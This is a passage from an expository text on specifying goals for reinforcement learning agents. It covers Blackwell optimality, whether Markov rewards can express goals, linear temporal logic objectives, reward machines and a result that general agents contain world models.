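Multiplying the discounted return by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives the average reward. For Direct the product is γ, which approaches 1. For Circuit it is γ²/(1 + γ + γ²), which approaches 1/3. The returns of Direct and Detour differ by γ, but this difference times 1 − γ approaches 0, so their average rewards are equal.

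In 1962, the statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard that keeps such differences. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself. Direct meets this standard, but Detour fails because its discounted sum is always γ less than Direct's. The standard also accounts for timing when totals are equal. A single visit to C at time 1 has the same total and average reward as a single visit at time 2, but the earlier visit is better for every γ between 0 and 1.

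Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a stationary policy that is Blackwell optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the range of discount factors divides into finitely many segments, each with a stationary policy that is optimal throughout the segment. The choice between the risky and safe routes has two segments, which meet at a discount factor of 0.909, and the safe route is Blackwell optimal.

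Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this standard means for tasks with a maximum length and a single prize for success. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful attempts take L steps on average, then for γ close to 1 its discounted prize is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)L].

As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks, so L affects the ranking of policies only when they have the same p. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore maximises the probability of success, then minimises the average length of successful attempts. Ayoub and colleagues applied this idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions. Each piece of reasoning text counted as a step, and a correct answer earned the prize. Training with a discount made the reasoning substantially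 shorter while keeping accuracy at the level reached without a discount.

Under Blackwell optimality, even a tiny gain in the probability of success outweighs any finite delay. Certain success after a million steps therefore ranks above a 99.9% chance of success after one step. Discounting produces the same ranking only if γ is above about 0.999999999. An agent with γ = 0.99 may seem far-sighted, but its discount factor is far too low to produce it.

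The threshold depends on the world and is usually hard to find. Dewanto and Gallagher warn against setting γ as high as possible, because this slows learning and rounding errors can hide the small differences that Blackwell optimality is meant to preserve. Mathematicians are still improving bounds on the threshold. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) includes a result for two-player games. If we fix one player's policy, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and a γ high enough for every such process is also high enough for the game.

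### Can people specify goals more easily than rewards?

One might expect people without technical training to find it easier to name a target than to assign numbers. Rani and colleagues tested this in a study they presented at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference. They recruited 30 people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Half wrote specifications for behaviour they saw in a video, and the other half predicted what behaviour a given specification would produce.

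The three tasks involved a robot that moves a suitcase, a set of blocks to stack, and a self-driving car that has to collect a passenger and charge its battery. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, and four or five actions. To specify a goal, participants chose the facts that should be true at the end. To specify a reward, they filled in a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot holds the suitcase. Everyone used both methods, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers checked the rewards by computing the best behaviour under them and comparing it with the video.

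In the main study, 15 people produced 45 specifications of each kind. Only 8 of the goals were correct, compared with 21 of the rewards. The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only along the way. For example, participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down before the end, and including this fact makes the goal impossible to achieve. In planning terms, they wrote a transient goal where the form allowed only achievement goals.

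Two smaller follow-up studies changed the materials. In the first, the videos highlighted facts when they became false. In the second, participants gave scores to facts alone, without actions, and did only the suitcase task.

| Study | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that become false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
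| Scores for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The advantage for rewards in the main study therefore seems to come from a misunderstanding about what a goal is, and it disappeared when the videos made the end state clearer. The scoring was also slightly more lenient for rewards. Four of the 21 rewards counted as correct allowed behaviours other than the one in the video, whereas a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Without those four, rewards would still have led 17 to 8.

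People predicted behaviour about equally well from goals and rewards. They chose the right video out of three in 42 of 45 cases with goals and 41 of 45 with rewards.

Participants nevertheless preferred goals to rewards. Of those who wrote specifications, 87% found goals easier and 73% found them more intuitive. They rated the mental demand of writing a goal at 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 12.7 for a reward, and writing a reward took about 1.8 times as long.

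Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The tasks were small and the result of every action was certain, so participants did not have to weigh a risk of failure against a delay. The statistical tests also treated the 45 responses as independent although they came from 15 people, which probably makes the differences in effort and time look more certain than they are.

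## What step-by-step rewards can and cannot express

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number the agent receives at each step. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a goal, what the reward may depend on, and what it means for a reward to express a goal.

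In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that the reward hypothesis is nearly trivial if the reward may depend on the whole history. Given a utility function over histories, a designer can set each step's reward to the change in utility at that step, so the rewards add up to the history's utility. The question is harder for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step.

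A reward matches a goal weakly if it makes the desired behaviour optimal, and strongly if it ranks all behaviours, including the bad ones, in the same order as the goal does.

### Rewards for places and rewards for moves

If the reward in the test world depends only on where the agent is, Circuit is optimal only when all three places give the same reward. Otherwise, an agent could do better by following Circuit until it reached a place with the highest reward and then staying there. It would receive the highest reward at every later step, while Circuit would keep passing through at least one place with a lower reward. When the three rewards are equal, every path receives the same reward, so all behaviours are optimal.

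If the reward can also depend on the action, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each of the moves A to B, B to C and C to A, and 0 for every other move. Circuit then earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10 when γ is 0.9, and any other path includes at least one step that earns 0. Detour earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, Visit earns 0.9 for its move from C back to A, and Direct and Stay earn nothing.

| Behaviour | Optimal under a reward for places if | Can a reward for moves make it the only optimum? |
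|---|---|---|
| Direct | C pays the most | yes |
| Detour | B and C tie for the most | yes |
| Visit | A and C tie for the most | no |
| Circuit | all three pay the same | yes |
| Stay | A pays the most | yes |

Rewards for places can express especially little in this world because the agent can go straight to the best place and stay there. If there were no direct move from A to C, a reward for being at C would make Detour the only optimum.

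The method used for Circuit works for any stationary policy without randomness, since the designer can reward exactly the moves the policy prescribes. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this makes the question of expressivity rather trivial if a task is just one such policy. It also means that all 27 stationary policies in the test world are optimal for some Markov reward.

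### Why no Markov reward singles out Visit

Visit leaves A at time 0, returns by time 2, and then stays there forever. If Visit is optimal, staying at A forever must be the best the agent can do from time 2, because otherwise it could switch to something better. The agent is also at A at time 0, with the same rewards ahead of it, so staying forever is also the best it can do at time 0. Stay is therefore optimal whenever Visit is.

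The algebra also shows what happens if the designer tries to make the trip worthwhile. Let x be the discounted reward for a round trip from A to C and back, and let S be the return of Stay. Visit's return is x + γ²S. If this is greater than S, a second trip raises the total again, because

x + γ²(x + γ²S) > x + γ²S.

For example, suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for the move from A to C and nothing for any other move. With γ = 0.9, one trip earns 1, two trips earn 1.81, and going back and forth forever earns 5.26. Any reward large enough to get the agent to run the errand once will also make it repeat the errand forever.

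### Three kinds of task

Some goals have no matching reward even when every acceptable behaviour is a stationary policy. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward Alice provides. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies, all of which must have a higher return than every other policy.
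- A partial ordering of policies, which can separate the excellent, the tolerable and the dangerous.
- A partial ordering of paths of a fixed length.

The orderings let Alice say more than "reach the goal". In a grid with a goal square and a fire, for example, if Alice names only the best policy, she doesn't say whether walking into the fire is worse than never moving.

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, there is a world and a task that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. The two policies that choose the same action in both states are therefore optimal too.

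The version for paths has an even shorter proof. If the two actions are 1 and 2, the good two-step paths are 1 then 2 and 2 then 1, and the bad ones are 1 then 1 and 2 then 2. Together, the good paths contain the same four steps as the bad paths, at the same times. The two pairs therefore have the same combined return, and the good paths can't both score higher than the bad ones.

In the test world, a similar task is to keep going round all three places in either direction. A reward that made both directions optimal would make both moves out of every place optimal, so going back and forth between A and B would be optimal as well.

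Alice could relax the requirement by letting the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. This makes some more tasks expressible, but not this one. If one direction were worse than the other, the agent could improve on it by changing its move at a single place. The changed policy would no longer go round in one direction, so it would be unacceptable, yet it would do at least as well as an acceptable one.

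The other counterexample concerns policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. If the agent starts at A in the test world, no reward can make "always go to A" better than "always stay put", because both policies produce the same path.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the theorem as if every finite world contained an inexpressible set of policies. This is too strong, because in a world with one state, Alice can express any set by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

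### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a matching reward if one exists and otherwise report that there is none. These work because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy takes that step. With γ = 0.9, Circuit's return is

3.69 r(A to B) + 3.32 r(B to C) + 2.99 r(C to A).

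Each requirement that one policy beat or equal another is a linear condition on the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such conditions, can find the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the largest possible margin. If that margin isn't above zero, no rewards match the task.

The program only needs to compare a set of acceptable policies with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, the agent could reach it from an acceptable one by improving its choice in one state at a time, and the first step out of the set would break one of the program's conditions. To single out Circuit, the program therefore checks six other policies instead of 26.

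The running time is polynomial in the size of the world and the task, but the task can be very large. Twenty states and three actions give about 3.5 billion policies to rank. If the rewards can take only a limited set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small worlds. The standard world had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The proportion with a matching reward was higher under the relaxed requirement, and it fell as the policies within a set became less alike. A random set of policies doesn't resemble a task that anyone would want done, so these proportions are weak evidence of how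 often a designer would run into the problem.

A second experiment used the algorithm to design a reward for a grid world in which 35% of moves slip sideways. Both acceptable policies were very cautious. Under either one, an agent next to the fire aims in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 runs, an agent trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of these policies. An agent trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, ended with behavior that didn't quite match either policy, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

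A reward that works in one world may fail in another. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In one world, action 1 stays put and action 2 switches states, so an agent doing the task ends up staying in the first state. In the other world, the actions' effects are swapped, so the agent ends up staying in the second. No reward that depends only on the state can express the task in both worlds. A reward for the actions themselves would work here, but Abel and colleagues suspect that it would fail in other examples.

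### A fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a set of policies, because if the designer has already listed the acceptable behaviour, the agent has nothing left to work out. They start instead from preferences between lotteries over finite histories, and ask what conditions these preferences must meet for a Markov reward to express them. They let the discount factor γ(t) vary with the step t, anywhere from 0 to 1.

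The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms guarantee a utility function u for histories. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same first step t comes before two different histories h and k. In terms of utility, it requires that

u(t then h) − u(t then k) = γ(t) [u(h) − u(k)].

A shared first step can therefore shrink the difference between two histories or leave it unchanged, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of "t then h" or k, and an even chance of "t then k" or h. Both lotteries have the same chance of going through t, and the agent must not care which history t delays.

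Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This follows from the axiom if we take k to be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The theorem has been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The theorem explains both counterexamples. Two policies that differ only in unreachable states produce the same histories, so an agent with preferences over histories must be indifferent between them. The task of going around in either direction violates the fifth axiom. After moving from A to B, the agent should prefer to continue to C, but after moving from C to B, it should prefer to continue to A, so at least one of these first steps must reverse its preference between the two continuations.

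Visit, in which the agent wants exactly one trip to C, fails for the same reason. At first the agent prefers a round trip to staying at home, but after one round trip it prefers staying at home. To represent this reversal, the discount factor for the trip would have to be negative. The preference isn't irrational, so the fifth axiom is better understood as a description of what Markov rewards can express than as a requirement on sensible goals.

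Comparing policies that never stop requires another rule. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some time on, the history it has produced so far is always at least as good. Suppose the agent gains 1 on entering C and loses 1 on leaving it, without discounting. Its running total is 1 when it is at C and 0 otherwise. Circuit never falls behind Stay and never gets ahead of Direct, so it ranks between them, even though its total does not converge. But the rule cannot rank Circuit against the same circuit in the opposite direction, because each repeatedly gets ahead of the other.

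*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also questions one of the standard axioms, completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare any two experiences. Someone may have no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast, but writing a goal as a reward assumes that such a measure exists.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own random choices. An agent can then value choosing unpredictably for its own sake, a preference that an ordinary expected sum of rewards cannot express.

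### Several objectives, risk and what the agent could do

Skalse and Abate study three classes of practical goals. They use the strong sense of matching, which requires the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because a learning agent rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex world.

The first class has several rewards and a rule for combining them. The rule might give one reward strict priority over another, maximise whichever total is smallest, count how many totals reach a threshold, or maximise one total while keeping another above a limit. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if a weighted sum of the rewards gives the same ranking.

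For example, suppose we score an agent in the test world by its discounted time at B or at C, whichever is smaller. With γ = 0.9, alternating between B and C gives 4.74 at B and 4.26 at C, for a score of 4.26. Going to either place and staying there scores 0. No weighted sum of the two times ranks alternating above both of these policies, because staying at the place with the larger weight always scores at least as well. A reward for moving between B and C would make alternating optimal, but would not rank all the other policies correctly.

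Limits on an average cause a different problem. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári suggests that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to specify with several objectives, one to maximise and others to restrict what the agent may do. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence. Suppose a delivery van may emit at most 1 unit on average:

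| Plan | Expected earnings | Expected emissions | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean route | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Dirty route | 3 | 2 | no |
| Even chance of clean route or staying in the depot | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Even chance of dirty route or staying in the depot | 1.5 | 1 | yes |

The clean route is better than the dirty one, but the order reverses when each is mixed with the same alternative in the same proportions. No expected utility can represent this ranking, whatever the reward depends on.

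Goals with strict priorities violate continuity instead, because no gain in the second objective makes up for any loss in the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such goals, in which the agent has several rewards ranked by importance.

The second class involves aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. Under a square-root utility, the first unit of reward adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41. A Markov reward can't shrink in this way, because it does not depend on how much reward the agent has already accumulated.

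Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable paths in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only in scale and origin. The two rewards therefore also rank every gamble the same way. The conceivable paths include sequences of states that may be impossible in a particular world. But in a world shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, a designer can make the agent as cautious as desired, because the state already determines what the agent has earned.

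The third class consists of modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. Every behaviour in the test world satisfies this instruction, but if the way back from C to A and B were blocked, any path that entered C would violate it. A penalty for entering C is therefore correct only when the way back is blocked.

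Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express any modal task in one known world, but that no single reward works in every world unless the task's modal part makes no real difference. They consider this a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is often meant for worlds the designer doesn't know. For a designer with a good model, it is only an inconvenience, because a computer can work out which states the agent can return from.

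In an earlier version of their work, titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate treat these three classes as a disproof of the hypothesis. The disproof succeeds if the reward must be Markov on a given set of states and if ordinary tasks count as goals. Bowling and colleagues can accept all the mathematics and reply that such goals violate at least one of their own axioms or assumptions. The remaining disagreement is about which preferences deserve to be called goals, and there the errand to C seems to support Skalse and Abate.

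### How a goal is written and what it means

Abel and Ho organise these results using a distinction from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is how it is written, for example as a table of rewards. Its semantics is what it stands for, which in their account is a preference ordering over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because rewards, like utilities, have no fixed scale or zero point.

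Potential-based shaping changes the syntax of a goal without changing its semantics. Syntax still matters in practice. For example, eating out less and cooking at home more may be nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for because the planner can start with a particular dish. Markov rewards are popular partly because methods based on the Bellman equation work well with them.

Abel and Ho list several goal languages and compare how much they can express:

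| Goal language | Expressive power compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|
| Logical conditions on states, as in classical planning | the same |
| Distributional methods, which track all possible returns and their probabilities | the same |
| Average reward, Blackwell optimality | greater |
| Risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic goals | greater |
| Satisficing | greater |
| Temporal logic, which describes events in order | greater, including conditions on time |
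| Programs that produce rewards | greater, including conditions on time |

"Greater" can only mean that a language expresses something a discounted Markov reward cannot, not that it also expresses everything a discounted reward can. Average reward, for example, can never rank Direct above Detour, because the first two steps don't affect the average and the behaviours are identical after that. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of writing objectives and arranges them in a partial order, which, unlike a single scale, allows for pairs in which each language can express something the other can't.

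The entry for logical conditions also depends on which sense of matching we use. Take the planning goal "reach C and remain", with no preference about how long it takes. A discounted reward can make Direct optimal, and Direct achieves the goal, so the reward and the goal match in the weak sense. They can't match in the strong sense. Let V be the return from leaving A for C at once, and let r be the reward for a step spent waiting at A. If waiting one step first makes no difference, then V = r + γV, so V = r/(1 − γ), which is also the return from staying at A forever. So when the discount factor is below 1, a reward that makes the agent indifferent to delay also makes it indifferent between going to C and never going.

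### Deriving states from goals

All these results take the states as given and establish which goals fit them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) instead derive the states from the goal. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. They group all the distributions that the goal ranks equally and call each group a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. The idea comes from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we call different objects "cups" because they serve the same purpose.

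In their example, six routes lead from a person's home to a park. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. In the test world, the errand to C likewise divides complete paths into those that go to C once and come home, and the rest.

To act on such a goal, the agent also needs to classify unfinished paths. At A, it should leave if it hasn't yet made a trip and stay if it has returned from one, although it can still succeed in either case. Grouping equally good outcomes is therefore not enough to define the states the agent needs while acting, because it must also remember whatever affects which continuations are good.

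Amir and colleagues argue that ordinary rewards would often require exponentially many states for this purpose. Their example is a rat that gets food only after visiting a series of places within set times. The argument holds for some tasks of this kind. If the rat can visit 20 places in any order, it has to remember which ones it has visited, and there are more than a million possible combinations. But if the order is fixed and a missed deadline ends the attempt, the rat needs only a record of its current stage and a clock. Amir and colleagues also predict that agents with telic states would learn such tasks faster.

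### Does a richer state solve the problem?

The usual reply to the counterexamples is that the modeller left something out of the state, and in many cases this is correct. Suppose the state records whether the agent has been to C, and the agent earns 1 for each step at A after such a visit. With γ = 0.9, Visit earns 8.1, Circuit earns 2.69, and the other three behaviours earn nothing, so Visit is now the only optimal behaviour. Likewise, if the state includes the previous place, rewarding the agent whenever it moves on to the third place makes the two directions round the circuit the only optimal behaviours.

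A running total can also let rewards express attitudes to risk. If the state includes the reward so far, the designer can set the reward at 1 for the first unit and 0.41 for the second, which gives the agent a square-root utility. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies states with such a running record and uses the results of Bowling and colleagues to relate these objectives to ordinary rewards.

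Abel and colleagues reply that the states are part of the problem Alice faces, and that changing them raises new questions. The agent must be able to observe or remember the added information, and it learns more slowly as the number of states grows. Some goals also need unlimited memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) shows that adding a finite memory captures many rewards that depend on the past, but not those that depend on an unlimited count of visits.

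Other work looks for the smallest sufficient addition to step-by-step rewards. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which an agent can evaluate preferences over full histories one step at a time, then reduces the history to a smaller state. One axiom requires the agent to always agree with its future self once it has seen the next state.

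No addition to the state helps with goals that violate independence, such as the limit on the van's average emissions. A penalty on the variance of the total has the same problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A richer state allows a reward that makes this policy optimal, and they conclude that this solves the problem. But the same agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, and a certain 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0. This violates independence, so no reward on any state can match the goal in the strong sense.

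A step-by-step reward can express any goal that satisfies the four standard axioms if the state is rich enough. In the extreme case, the state is the entire path so far. No state then occurs twice, and the designer can make any path the only optimum, even an aimless one. Such a reward has the same defect as an unrestricted utility function, because it rules out no behavior. It also takes many more numbers to specify. A Markov reward for moves in the test world takes nine, whereas a separate utility for every ten-step path takes 59,049.

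## Conditions on the whole path

A goal can also be a condition that each complete path either meets or fails. Such a condition can depend on the order in which things happen and how often they happen. The errand to C, which no Markov reward can single out, can be written as a condition of this kind in one line.

### Linear temporal logic

The standard language for these conditions is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking that programs behave as intended. A formula combines statements about the present state, such as "at C", using "and", "or", "not" and four operators that refer to time.

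| Operator | Symbols | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| next p | X p | p is true at the following step |
| eventually p | F p | p is true at that step or some later one |
| always p | G p | p is true at that step and every later one |
| p until q | p U q | q is true at that step or a later one, and p is true at every step before then |

A path satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the path's first step. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control problems. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", driving a car out of a valley is "eventually at the goal", and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is "eventually always up". If actions can fail, the agent maximises the probability that its path satisfies the formula. For "eventually in the target set", this is the MAXPROB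 problem from planning.

In the test world, short formulas separate the five behaviours:

| Goal | Formula | Behaviours that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually C | F C | Direct, Detour, Visit, Circuit |
| Eventually always C | F G C | Direct, Detour |
| Always A | G A | Stay |
| At C once, and from the next step always at A | ¬C U (C ∧ X G A) | Visit |
| B and C again and again | G F B ∧ G F C | Circuit |

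The formula for Visit needs "until" to exclude extra trips. Without it, F (C ∧ X G A) would also accept an agent that went to C ten times before settling at A. In the formula for Circuit, G F C means that the agent will visit C again, however long it has been moving. An agent that went back and forth between B and C forever would also satisfy this formula. To require the full round, the modeller can specify each move, starting with "always, if at A, then next at B". Joining the resulting formula by "or" to one for the opposite order gives the goal of going round in either direction, which no Markov reward on the three places can express.

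A formula, like a target set, is either satisfied or not, with no partial credit. An agent that goes to C, returns home and then goes to B once in the next million steps fails as completely as one that never left home.

Temporal logic also doesn't separate purposeful behaviour from aimless behaviour. For any path that ends in a repeating pattern, however pointless, some formula accepts only that path. No formula does this for a path that never settles into a repeating pattern, because every formula that accepts a path also accepts one that ends in a repeating pattern. This restriction excludes very little that anyone would want to exclude. As with utility functions, a preference for short descriptions does more to separate purposeful from aimless behaviour.

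### Reward machines

An agent that chooses one action at a time needs to know how much of the goal it has already achieved. *Reward Machines* adds a small memory to track this. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward function for each state.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee" and changes to "has coffee" when the robot reaches a coffee machine. Arriving at the office then gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while arriving without coffee gives no reward. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. Given only the robot's location, the reward depends on the past, but it is Markov for pairs of location and memory state, so the usual learning methods work on those pairs.

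The earlier reward that singled out Visit, by recording whether the agent had been to C, corresponds to a machine with two memory states:

| Memory state | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| Has not been to C | 0 everywhere | changes to "has been to C" on arrival at C |
| Has been to C | 1 for each step at A, 0 elsewhere | stays the same |

With γ = 0.9, Visit earns 8.1, as before, Circuit earns 2.69, and the other three earn nothing. Visit succeeds under both the machine and the formula, but the two differ on other paths. Going to C through B before returning home also satisfies the formula, but earns only 7.29. Circuit fails the formula but still earns a reward.

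An agent that knows the machine can also learn faster. After each step, it can work out what reward the same step would have received in every other memory state, and learn from all of these cases. For example, an agent that moves from B to A before visiting C gets no reward, but it can still learn that the same move gives a reward of 1 after a visit to C.

Another method in the paper trains a separate policy for each change of memory state. This often works quickly, but it can miss the best overall path. In the coffee task, the policy for fetching coffee leads the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even if a different one would make the whole trip shorter.

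### Goals that no finite experience settles

A finite path can confirm "eventually C" but can't rule it out, because the agent might still reach C, while it can rule out "always A" but can't confirm it. It can neither confirm nor rule out "eventually always C", because an agent that has spent a million steps at C may leave, and one that has left may return and stay.

Yang and colleagues prove that this limits what a learning algorithm can guarantee. They consider algorithms that explore an unknown world for a limited number of steps and then, with high probability, produce a nearly optimal policy. The number of steps may grow moderately with the size of the world and with the accuracy and confidence required, but it must be enough for every world of that size. Such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a path satisfies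 the formula. "At A for the first two steps" meets this condition, but none of the five goals in the table does.

The reason is clearest in a pair of worlds that differ only in what two actions do. In one world, action 1 takes the agent to the goal with a small probability p, and action 2 takes it to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. In the other world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, and one that always takes the wrong action never does. Until the agent first moves, it can only guess which world it is in.

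After N attempts, the chance of having seen one is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 10% if p is 0.001 and N is 100. To be at least 90% sure of learning a good policy in either world, the agent needs at least log 0.2/log(1 − p) attempts. That is about 160 if p is 0.01 and about 1,600 if p is 0.001. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed number of attempts is enough for all such worlds. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example, the number of steps needed rose steeply as p fell.

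The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible world, but it does not rule out learning. A guarantee is still possible if the designer knows that every transition that can occur has a probability of at least one in a hundred, or if the designer replaces "always" with "for the next hundred steps". Some algorithms instead report how far from optimal their policy might be, though this bound may not exclude the worst possible performance.

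Discounting also removes the difficulty. If reaching the goal at time T scores γᵀ instead of 1, then with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001 the best policy scores only about 0.009. An agent that chooses the wrong action loses less than 0.01, so its policy counts as nearly optimal.

But this works only because discounting changes the goal. "Eventually" now means closer to "soon", and "always" means "for a while", because breaking the rule 100 steps from now carries a penalty of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Discounting can also change which policy is best, as it did when the risky route beat the safe one.

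Other researchers have tried to stay closer to the original logic. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* reviews several methods that translate a formula into a machine with rewards and extra parameters.

According to this 2023 review, in all of these translations the best policy for the rewards becomes the best policy for the formula only as the parameters approach a limit they can never reach. An early translation from 2014 was also wrong in some cases, and later work corrected it.

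### What success at these goals reveals about an agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of temporal goals, we can work out from its policy how its world behaves.

In one formal model, the simplest goals combine a set of states and actions with "now", "next" or "eventually". A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and a composite goal is a set of such lists, of which the agent must complete at least one. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest list. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This composite goal has two lists, one for each cleaning order, and a depth of 3.

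The agent gets only one attempt at each stage. If the goal is "eventually C, next A", an agent that first arrives at C and then moves to B fails, even if it later goes from C to A. The class leaves out "always", so it can't fully express Visit. It can approximate Visit with a goal such as "eventually C, then A for each of the next ten steps", which has depth 11.

The agent in the theorem takes any goal as an input and chooses actions to suit it. It must be δ-optimal for every goal up to depth n, with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. The world must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the state and doesn't choose at random. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

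√[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, which is five times P.

The proof in effect works by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose the move from A to C sometimes fails, and we want to know how often it works. We give the agent a goal that involves trying the move ten times, and its first action commits it to either at most k successes or more than k. If the move works with probability 0.7, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6" when k is 6, because that has a probability of 0.65. When k is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a probability of 0.62. A switch at 7 out of 10 suggests that the move works about 70% of the time.

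More attempts give a finer estimate, but each one adds two stages to the goal, so ten attempts need a goal of depth 21. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound. We only need the agent's first action for each bet, so the agent never has to make the ten attempts.

This result does not apply to agents that pursue only next-step goals, because they need to know which action is best but not how good it is. An agent that can reach C by two actions makes the same choice whether they succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for every next-step goal places no limits on the transition probabilities. The result can also fail to apply to an agent with one fixed goal, since "always go to C" reveals almost nothing about how often the move succeeds.

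"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. The theorem shows that we can compute a world model from the policy, but not that the agent plans with one, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A giant look-up table with a good action for every goal and history would also contain a world model in this sense. So the theorem doesn't solve Altair's agent structure problem, but it does show that the policy must carry information about the world.

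In the experiments, agents learned about a random world with 20 states and five actions by taking between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.17 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth 10, and 0.03 for the most experienced with depths of 200 or more. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them, but the method still worked well on average. However, each agent had built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, so the experiments show that the method can recover an existing model, but not whether agents trained without one end up with the same information.

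### Random choices, hidden states and very deep goals

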